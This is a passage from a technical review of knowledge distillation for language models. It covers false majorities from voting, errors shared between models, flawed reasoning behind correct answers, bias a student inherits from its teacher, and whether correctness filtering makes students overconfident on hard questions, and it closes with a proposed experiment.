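Another option is to abstain. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) rewards the leading answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 points. It also penalises answers that are both rare and written with above-average uncertainty. In the example, the wrong answer leads by 50% to 30%, so it would still earn the reward. Abstention helps when votes are scattered, but it doesn't filter out a mistake that the model makes consistently.

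The results fit that limit. Adding abstention to plain voting raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 2.6% to 8.4%, but lowered its accuracy on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, from 31.6% to 29.5%. With a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, accuracy on Minerva peaked at 14.5% under plain voting and then collapsed during training, but reached 41.6% with abstention. Abstention raised that model's average over five tests by 7.7 points, or by about 2.8 points without Minerva.

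Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, take a second vote from an altered copy of the same model. They make a temporary copy, apply one training step that lowers the probability of the tokens it was most confident about, and sample again. If an answer has share p₀ among the original samples and p₁ among the new ones, its score is

2p₀p₁ / (p₀ + p₁),

which is high only if both shares are high. In the example, the right answer would win narrowly, by 0.34 to 0.33, if the altered copy gave it 40% of the time and the attractive wrong answer 25% of the time. The alteration therefore has to weaken the wrong answer a great deal more than the right one, and nothing in the method guarantees that.

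Chen and colleagues apply the vote to easier problems instead. For each problem the model is unsure about, it writes three simpler related problems and tries each eight times. The method keeps up to two that the model answers consistently. A fixed copy of the model then reads the worked solutions to those problems, without the final answers, and supplies token probabilities for the student's attempts at the original problem.

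A simplified model explains why votes are more reliable on easier problems. If a solution has k steps and each attempt gets any given step right with probability at most p, two attempts agree with probability at most pᵏ. At p = 0.9, this bound is 59% for five steps and 12% for twenty. The proof assumes independent mistakes at each step, so it doesn't cover the repeated errors that cause false majorities.

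Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, audited the easier problems and judged 78% of those the method kept to be well posed and correctly answered, compared with 27% of those it rejected. When the vote on the original problem was wrong, 81% of the kept easier problems passed the audit, so they were just as sound where plain voting had failed.

The table gives each repair's average score on the tests its researchers used. For Chen and colleagues, "plain voting" means the teacher copy sees the model's own majority-vote solution, and "true answers" means it sees a reference solution.

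| Repair | Student | Plain voting | With the repair | With true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool checks (Liao and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | 67.9% | n/a |
| Abstention (Yan and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-3B | 33.1% | 34.7% | n/a |
| Altered copy (Du and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.2% | 50.9% | 53.5% |
| Easier problems (Chen and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B, without thinking mode | 49.5% | 54.2% | 46.3% |

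The rows come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The repair closed about a fifth of the gap between plain voting and training on true answers for Du and colleagues' largest model, and most of the gap for their two smaller models.

Easier problems produced the largest gain, but fixing false majorities cannot explain it, because easier problems also outperformed true solutions. With the same training recipe, Qwen3-4B scored 9.3 points lower when a true solution replaced the easier problems and 8.9 points lower when the model's own majority solution replaced them, so the solution's correctness made little difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that a worked solution ties the teacher copy's scores to one path that the student cannot see, whereas easier problems help the teacher copy judge the student's own steps. In thinking mode, all three versions scored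 within about half a point of one another.

Unrepaired majority votes can also be useful training data. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter model to judge which of two answers to a question about an image is better. For questions with short answers, they paired the model's most common answer, if it appeared at least five times, with a randomly chosen different answer, and labelled the common one as better. Four rounds of training raised the judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a test of such judgements, from 38.3% to 53.8%. The training also used longer answers with planted errors, so the votes may account for only part of that gain.

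Lin and colleagues also built pairs in which the better answer matched a reference and the worse one did not, but they note that a reference answer may not match the distinctions the model can reliably make. Requiring five identical answers selects questions on which the model is consistent, and the judge may learn more from those than from questions the model answered correctly once by luck. The judge learns comparison from the pairs, so an occasional false majority does less harm than it would in a set of solutions to copy. If the other answer in the pair is also wrong, for instance, the judge does not learn to reject a right answer.

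### Errors that different models share

A developer could instead get the second opinion from a different model, hoping it makes different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

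| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected if models picked wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for company and architecture. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed.

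Random choice is a weak baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Two people who studied from different books would probably also choose the same wrong option more often than chance. The cause of the agreement matters less for a filter, because a wrong answer that both models choose will pass.

Kim and colleagues also graded models using another model, the judge, whose answers served as the key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and understated the accuracy of stronger models because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. In distillation the teacher is often the strongest model available, so a weaker judge will reject some of the teacher's best answers and accept the mistakes the two models share. This may partly explain why GPT-4o-mini's verdicts were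 a poor filter for DeepSeek-R1's answers.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two causes of a shared mistake. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If both error rates are 10% and the errors are independent, they coincide on 1% of false claims. That share rises to 3.3% if the errors have a correlation of 0.26, and to 4.2% if the correlation is 0.36. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers the share from 4.2% to 2.0%.

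Gorbett and colleagues measured the two correlations using 15 open models and five datasets. One is the average for pairs of models within the same family, and the other is the average for pairs from different families. They used a small trained classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal activations. Pairing across families cut the rate of shared mistakes only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a different type of classifier it raised the rate from 8.4% to 8.9%. A developer choosing a second checker should therefore consider accuracy first and family second.

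They also propose a check that needs no answer key. Each model judges a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept only the false claim, which is how models that rarely contradict themselves make almost all of their errors.

Larger panels have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote scored 0.843 and the best single model scored 0.905, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Questions that only one or two models missed may have raised that figure, since so few wrong answers are more likely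 to match.

Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, which is true compared with the best model. But the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, which averaged about 0.75. It falls short of the best model partly because it counts the weakest models equally with the strongest. A developer who knows which model is best is better off using it as the teacher, but a vote is a reasonable choice for one who does not.

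### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Checking against an answer key removes wrong answers that win a majority vote, but most keys cover only the final answer. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical reasoning model, warns that a model can choose the correct option on a multiple-choice question through illogical or factually wrong reasoning. It cites a study in which GPT-4V correctly diagnosed skin lesions but did not recognise that two pictures showed the same condition from different angles.

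Lucky guesses make up a larger share of the passing traces on harder questions. Suppose a teacher works out the answer to a four-option question in 5% of its attempts and guesses in the rest. It guesses right in about 24% of attempts, so more than four in five of the passing traces have no sound reasoning behind the answer. If it works out the answer in 90% of attempts, that share falls below 3%. Lucky guesses are much rarer when the answer is a number or a formula, which is one reason to prefer such questions for distillation.

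A model judge can read the reasoning, but it catches some flaws better than others. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested judges on reasoning with planted contradictions, invented facts or missing steps. How well they found the first two kinds of flaw hardly depended on the wording of the instructions. For missing steps, the wording mattered enormously:

| Instructions to the judge | Flawed traces caught | Sound traces wrongly flagged | Flawed share of kept traces, if half were flawed at the start |
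|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 31% | 20% | 46% |
| List of error types | 79% | 20% | 21% |
| Aimed at missing steps | 90% | 50% | 17% |

The last column follows from the other two. With generic instructions, the judge discards a fifth of the sound traces and leaves the data almost as flawed as before. With instructions to look for missing steps, it discards half of the sound traces, a serious loss on problems where they are already scarce.

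*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) compares several traces for the same question and keeps only the steps that many of them share. This can remove an occasional mistake or needless detour and fill in a step that one trace skipped. It assumes that errors are rare among the traces, so a faulty step that the teacher takes every time will stay in. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), a second model reads the question and the reasoning, then predicts the answer. If it cannot reach the same answer, the written reasoning probably leaves something out, so this test could also serve as a filter.

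A trace's steps can be sound even if the teacher did not use them to reach its answer. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* notes that a trace may omit the factors that produced the answer, or justify an answer that the model chose for another reason. A student that copies such a trace learns an argument that did not lead its teacher to the answer, though the argument may still be useful.

Correct traces can also differ in quality without containing errors. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* compares two sets of correct traces, one written by a finished teacher and the other saved from earlier versions of that teacher during its reinforcement learning. Students fine-tuned on the saved traces did worse. The paper suggests that the earlier versions, even when they answered correctly, had not yet acquired the habits that make the final teacher worth copying. An answer check cannot detect that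 difference, just as it cannot detect unrelated text after a correct program.

The harm from faulty reasoning probably depends on the subject. In mathematics, wrong steps did little damage to Yu, Liang and colleagues' student models. Medicine is more worrying, because a trace may state a false fact about a drug and still pass the filter by ending with the correct multiple-choice answer.

### How students inherit and amplify a teacher's bias

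Distillation can raise a student's average accuracy while lowering it on the cases the teacher handles worst. *Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) compared image classifiers trained on true labels alone with classifiers that also learned from a teacher's probabilities. The table gives the change in accuracy on ImageNet, in percentage points, for networks of different depths. "Worst ten" is the average over the ten classes with the lowest accuracy.

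| Student's layers | Teacher's layers | Change on the worst ten classes | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | −0.43 | +0.39 |
| 18 | 50 | −1.00 | −0.09 |
| 34 | 50 | −2.05 | +0.39 |
| 34 | 34 | −2.60 | +0.42 |
| 18 | 34 | −3.60 | +0.15 |
| 18 | 18 | −3.80 | −0.13 |

The worst classes lost accuracy in every row, even where the average rose, but this did not happen on every dataset. Distillation raised worst-class accuracy by 3.33 points on the standard CIFAR-100 and lowered it by 1.46 points on a version with very unequal class sizes.

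To find the cause, Lukasik and colleagues sorted the classes of the unequal version into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. In half the groups, the teacher on average gave a wrong class a higher probability than the right one. The student generally did even worse than the teacher on these groups, so it had amplified the teacher's errors. They then reduced the teacher's influence on the classes it handled badly. In many cases this improved the student's accuracy on those classes and kept most of the average gain.

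The teacher's mistakes were measured on test images, because a large network gets nearly all of its own training images right. A correctness filter applied to those training images would have passed almost everything and left the bias in place. Similarly, a language model teacher trained on a public problem set may pass every check on those problems, yet make systematic mistakes on new ones.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PCoreSet*, calculate how much of a teacher's bias reaches a student that also has true labels. They study image classifiers whose teachers' predictions fall into a few clusters, with centres μ₁, μ₂ and so on. If the training gives weight λ to the true label y and 1 − λ to the teacher, the student's predictions lie close to

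λy + (1 − λ)μₖ,

where μₖ is the centre of the cluster that contains the teacher's prediction. Take a teacher that gives the right class a probability of only 0.2. With λ at 0.5, the student aims for 0.6. With no true labels, λ is 0 and the student aims for 0.2, however many examples it sees. Kang and colleagues put the pattern to use by asking people to label the images whose predictions lie farthest from those already labelled, and this beat random selection for all the teachers and students they tried.

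Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, prove that more data does not remove an inherited bias of this kind. Their theorem concerns kernel ridge regression, a method that fits smooth curves and pulls its estimates toward zero. The teacher has a fixed bias and learns from a different mix of inputs than the student will face. If the student matches the teacher's predictions, its error stays above some constant at any sample size.

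Yamamoto and Wainwright's alternative is to use the same teacher to predict the student's errors. Suppose the true value is 10 and the teacher always estimates 80% of whatever it is trying to predict. A student that copies the teacher settles at 8. Under the new method, the student starts at 0 and the teacher estimates its error as 8, so the student moves to 8. The remaining error is 2, which the teacher estimates as 1.6, so the student moves to 9.6, and then to 9.92 in the next step. Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that in the kernel setting this method improves with more data at the best possible rate.

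The method needs labelled examples to measure the student's errors, and it fails when the teacher's estimates contain no information about the correction. For example, a teacher that always estimated zero would leave the student at zero. Distillation from finished text usually has no measurement of the student's errors, because the student trains on whatever the teacher wrote.

The student's own training can also introduce bias. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) proves for a linear model that distillation exaggerates gradient descent's existing bias toward some solutions. This can happen even when the teacher is right, and the paper argues that a student may do better by deviating from its teacher, as long as the deviations are not arbitrary.

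A filter can only select among the teacher's outputs, so it cannot correct a bias they all share. Repeated self-training on the selected outputs also pulls the model toward the checker's own biases.

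## Whether filtering makes the student overconfident on hard questions

An error the student inherits from the teacher does less harm when the student expresses low confidence in it, because users then know to check the answer. Filtering may remove that warning, because the remaining data no longer shows how often the teacher failed. Researchers have tested parts of this argument, but apparently nobody has compared the calibration of students trained on filtered and unfiltered outputs on easy and hard questions separately.

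### How researchers measure calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right. With n_b answers in bin b and N answers in total,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|.

ECE uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, so it cannot distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, keeps the sign.

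Confidence can mean at least three things. Token probability is the probability a model gives its answer, such as the letter B on a multiple-choice test. Agreement is the share of sampled answers that match the most common one. Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model writes when asked how sure it is. These measures can differ widely for the same model. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense tested the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B on MMLU in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.04 when they asked whether an answer was correct and read the probability of "true", and 0.52 when they asked for a percentage. A filter might therefore damage one kind of confidence but not another.

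Calibration error averaged over a whole test can hide overconfidence on hard questions. Suppose a student is perfectly calibrated on 900 easy questions but answers 100 hard ones with 0.9 confidence and 0.2 accuracy. The gap on the hard questions is 0.7, but they are a tenth of the test, so the ECE is only 0.07. The ECE would be zero if the student gave every question 0.9 confidence and got 880 of the easy ones and 20 of the hard ones right, because all 1,000 answers would fall in one bin with an accuracy of 0.9.

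Real models are worse calibrated on harder tests. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) reports an average expected calibration error (ECE) over five models of 0.110 on GSM8K, 0.359 on MATH problems and 0.632 on AIME 2025, with confidence derived from entropy. Overconfidence on hard questions is therefore common, so finding it in a student trained on filtered data would not show that the filter caused it. Post-training can also worsen calibration in general. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised the ECE of six models by 13.1 percentage points on average, while accuracy rose by 3.7 points.

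### How a filter could remove the signs of doubt

Suppose a teacher solves a problem in 30% of its attempts. A student trained on all the attempts learns to vary its answer as the teacher does, so disagreement among its answers is a fair sign that any one of them may be wrong. A correctness filter keeps only the successful 30%, so the training loss is lowest for a student that gives the right answer every time. Certainty is justified on that problem because the student has seen the solution, but the student may also become certain about new problems of the same difficulty that it can't reliably solve.

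Written doubt also disappears. "I don't know" never matches a reference answer, so the filter rejects every admission of ignorance, and the student gets no example of when to decline. Hedged answers pass only if they are right. Suppose the teacher expresses doubt in 20% of its right traces and 60% of its wrong ones:

| Problem | Pass rate | Traces with doubt, before filtering | Traces with doubt, after filtering |
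|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 24% | 20% |
| Hard | 0.3 | 48% | 20% |

Before filtering, the teacher hedges twice as often on the hard problem as on the easier one, which could teach the student when to hedge. After filtering, hedging is equally common on both. This assumes that the teacher's hedging depends only on whether its trace is right. If the teacher also hedges more on hard problems that it solves, some of the difference remains after filtering.

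Confidence and consensus filters remove doubt too, and when a false majority passes, the student sees a wrong answer with no dissenting trace.

*Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) gives a reason to check whether filtering reduces expressed uncertainty, although the study edited traces instead of selecting among them. The teacher saw the true diagnosis while writing and often mentioned it in phrases such as "the ground truth is". Singh et al. trained one student on the raw traces and another on the same traces with those phrases deleted. The second student corrected itself 0.15 times per response, compared with 0.83 for the first, and expressed uncertainty 2.12 times, compared with 4.53. It was more accurate, but still got only 19.6% of the diagnoses right. Some of the lost doubt was probably an artefact, since the raw traces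 taught the first student to invent a "ground truth" and then argue with it. Even so, a small change to the data more than halved the student's written uncertainty on a task where it was usually wrong.

### Why right answers alone need not cause overconfidence

Ordinary supervised training also uses only correct answers, and it can produce calibrated models. The standard loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a student that cannot tell two kinds of problem apart minimises its loss by splitting its probability between their answers. Filtering interferes with this when it removes one kind entirely.

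Suppose two kinds of problem are equally common and look the same to the student. Method A solves the first kind. On both kinds, the teacher tries method A in 60% of its attempts and method B in 40%. The table compares the case where B solves the second kind with the case where neither method does. Each entry is the share of the student's answers that would come from method A. When A is the more common choice, this share is also the student's agreement.

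| Training data | B solves the second kind | Neither method solves it |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Correct outputs | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| One correct output per problem | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Method A is right on half of new problems in every case. When method B solves the second kind of problem, the filter does not raise the student's confidence, and keeping only one trace per problem makes the student perfectly calibrated. When neither method solves the second kind, the filter removes all of those problems, and the student becomes certain of an answer that is right half the time. On this account, the student becomes overconfident mainly because of the lost coverage, and the number of correct traces per problem matters less.

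A confidence filter keeps only the outputs on which the teacher's confidence is above a threshold. If the teacher is calibrated, the outputs it gives a confidence of 0.95 are right 95% of the time, and a student that learns those probabilities will be calibrated on similar problems. The kept data do not determine the student's confidence on problems below the threshold, so that confidence depends on how the student extrapolates.

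Many teachers are poorly calibrated even before filtering. The teacher in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) had a mean confidence of 74.5% and an accuracy of 44.7%. The paper trains the student on probabilities from a small classifier that reads the teacher's internal activations. This classifier was much better calibrated, with a mean confidence of 52% and an accuracy of 50.3%. The student had a low accuracy of 29.4% but was reasonably well calibrated, with a mean confidence of 35.5%.

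### What happens when training narrows the teacher's outputs

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, cleanly tested the effect of discarding a teacher's less likely outputs at the level of single tokens. They trained 198-million-parameter students to predict ordinary text, using teachers of several sizes whose expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.4% to 0.6%. One group of students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, while the other learned only the token the teacher ranked first.

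Students trained on the teacher's full probabilities were well calibrated, and more training data improved their calibration further. Students trained only on the teacher's top token were overconfident. If a teacher gives one word a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, the top-token student always sees the first word, so it moves toward certainty but is right only 60% of the time. These students had lower expected calibration error (ECE) with larger teachers, perhaps because larger teachers' top tokens are right more often, so dropping the other tokens removes less uncertainty. More training data increased their ECE because they fit the biased target more closely.

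This treatment resembles a very strict confidence filter with no check for correctness. It also suggests that sampling settings matter, because a teacher that samples tokens from its full distribution reproduces its uncertainty in the text, while one that always takes the most likely token does not.

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, found that self-training can also cause overconfidence. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model answered 3,000 trivia questions, trained on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds without a filter. They tested it on 600 multiple-choice questions. Because it began with a mean confidence of 0.963 and an accuracy of 0.573, they first rescaled its probabilities to calibrate it, then measured how far it drifted. Accuracy hardly changed, but confidence rose by 0.049. Among the fifth of questions on which the model was most confident,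 accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

In theory, self-training should not do this. If a model with probabilities p(y) trains on exact samples of its own output, the average update is

Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Sumit and colleagues traced the sharpening to two departures from that ideal: training on each answer twice, and leaving out unlikely tokens when sampling. With both removed, the entropy of the model's answers stayed flat over the rounds.

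Adding a filter changes the sum. If the filter accepts output y at a fixed rate a(y), the average update over accepted outputs is

Σ p(y) a(y) ∇ log p(y) / A = ∇ log A,

where A is the acceptance rate on that problem. Training with a perfect correctness filter therefore pushes up the pass rate, as intended. Whether the student stays calibrated depends on whether its accuracy on new problems rises as much as its confidence.

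Sumit and colleagues tested a filter that kept the more confident half of the answers in each round. The model drifted toward overconfidence by 0.046, compared with −0.003 when it trained on a random half for the same number of steps. This is the most direct comparison of a filter with a matched control, but the filtered result comes from one run, and the random-half result varied by about 0.02 across three runs. The researchers did not group the test questions by difficulty or test a correctness filter.

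In another of their experiments, replacing half of each round's answers with reference answers made the model underconfident instead, by 0.190. The replacements were all correct, so training on correct answers does not always make a model more confident. This is probably because a reference answer can be one the model had given low probability, which teaches it to spread probability over more answers. A correctness filter on the model's own outputs keeps only answers it could already produce. If that explanation is right, adding reference solutions for the problems a model never solves could improve calibration as well as coverage.

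### Cases in which distillation improved calibration

In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), distillation raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on medical exam questions from 74.7% to 84.1%, with answers chosen by majority vote over 64 samples, and lowered its expected calibration error (ECE). However, the rate of errors in its reasoning steps rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. Calibration on final answers can therefore improve while the reasoning becomes less reliable, and a user who reads the steps may still trust the model too much.

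The form of the training loss matters as well. Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation*, study on-policy distillation. The usual loss adjusts a token with student probability p_S and teacher probability p_T in proportion to

(1 − p_S) log(p_T / p_S),

which almost vanishes when the student is confident. Their replacement uses p_T − p_S. For a token at 0.95 that the teacher puts at 0.6, the size of the correction rises from 0.023 to 0.35. About 72% of the student's tokens had a probability above 0.9, and they received only 2.4% of the total training signal under the usual loss, compared with 46.5% under the new one.

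Cao and colleagues measured agreement on 500 MATH problems, with eight samples per problem. The student trained with the new loss was more accurate and had a lower ECE. A teacher's probabilities can therefore reduce a student's misplaced certainty, which a set of finished correct solutions cannot do directly. The experiment compared the two losses without filtering and averaged the results over all difficulty levels.

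Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) make the strongest theoretical case for harm in *The Illusion of Certainty*. They study a teacher that is a copy of the student but also sees extra material, such as a correct solution. They prove that if this material raises the teacher's chance of success, the teacher's success rate is too high a target for the student's confidence. For example, a student that solves a problem 30% of the time might learn to state 90% confidence from a teacher that solves it 90% of the time with the solution in view. Selecting successful traces could create the same kind of mismatch.

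They conclude that such distillation worsens overconfidence. Their own figures for stated confidence are more mixed. The table shows one of the two distillation methods they tested:

| Model and task | Mean confidence before | Mean confidence after | Overconfidence gap before | Overconfidence gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science questions | 0.897 | 0.972 | 58.7 points | 48.1 points |
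| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 0.971 | 0.996 | 32.4 | 32.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science questions | 0.831 | 0.882 | 49.3 | 43.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 0.911 | 0.981 | 36.7 | 30.5 |

Confidence rose in every row, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them narrowed. The other method also narrowed the gap in all four settings. Stated confidence could still become less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. On tool use, the chance that a right answer from Qwen3-8B had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 39.6% to 8.5%, because the model's stated confidence was almost always near the maximum.

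### Stated confidence follows the training labels

A developer can change a student's stated confidence without changing its answers. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B answer trivia questions and state its confidence. They replaced the stated confidence with estimates from a classifier that reads the model's internal activations, then trained a student on the edited traces. In one trace, the model wrongly named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. They changed the confidence to the classifier's estimate of 66 and kept the wrong answer in the data.

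They tested the students on three other sets of factual questions, which were hard for the model:

| Source of the confidence in the training traces | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no new training | 0.542 | 25.8% |
| The model's own stated numbers | 0.522 | 28.1% |
| Agreement among its answers | 0.236 | 28.1% |
| Its pass rate on the question | 0.227 | 27.8% |
| Classifier on its activations | 0.113 | 27.9% |

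All the students were about equally accurate, but their calibration depended on the confidence levels stated in the training text. A student trained on overconfident statements repeats them, with or without a filter. A correctness filter could make this worse because it keeps only traces with correct answers, where high confidence looks justified.

The pass-rate row suggests a fix that takes little extra work. A developer who filters by correctness has already measured each problem's pass rate and could write it into the kept traces. For the problem with a 30% pass rate, each kept trace would then end with the right answer and a stated confidence of 30%. Zhang, Peng and colleagues do something similar with the student's own pass rate. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, this reduced the gap from 32.0 points to −0.7 without lowering accuracy. The student's pass rate is the better target when the teacher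 is much stronger than the student.

Developers who have access to the teacher's probabilities can also train on them. The multiple-choice model in *GLiDE* (2026) gets its calibration this way, with no correction after training.

None of this reveals a mistake that the model makes consistently. Xi and colleagues also asked multiple-choice questions with the options in four orders. When the model gave the same wrong answer in all four, its confidence was still between 0.65 and 0.89 for every source of confidence they tried.

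### An experiment that would isolate the filter

Comparing a student with its teacher is not enough. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found a distilled model more decisive and internally confident than its more cautious teacher, but the two differ in much more than the filter. The right comparison is between students that share a starting model, a teacher and an amount of training. Four training sets would separate the possible causes:

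| Training set | Problems | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original mix | Random |
| 2 | Same mix as the kept set | Random |
| 3 | Same mix as the kept set | Correct only |
| 4 | Original mix | Correct only, with reference solutions where the teacher never succeeds |

Comparing sets 1 and 2 would show the effect of losing hard problems. Comparing sets 2 and 3 would show the effect of losing, on the remaining problems, wrong answers and answers where the teacher admits it doesn't know. Set 4 would test whether restoring the missing problems undoes the harm, though the reference solutions may also differ in style from the teacher's.

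Researchers would then have to group new test questions by difficulty, measured by a separate model's pass rate over many attempts. Grouping them by whether the student answered correctly would make even a perfectly calibrated student look overconfident on the questions it missed, because such a student is still wrong on a tenth of the answers it gives with 0.9 confidence. With 400 hard questions and an accuracy near 20%, chance moves the measured accuracy by about 2 points, so a 10-point difference in the overconfidence gap would be easy to see. Researchers would also need several training runs per set, because the runs of Sumit and colleagues varied so much.

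Sampling the filtered and unfiltered students of *In Good GRACEs* repeatedly would be an easy first step. But those students were trained on GSM8K, which has few questions hard enough to test this, and the filter removed questions as well as wrong answers, which mixes the effects of sets 2 and 3. If the students of sets 2 and 3 were equally calibrated on hard questions and the student of set 1 was better calibrated, developers could keep strict filters and focus on coverage.
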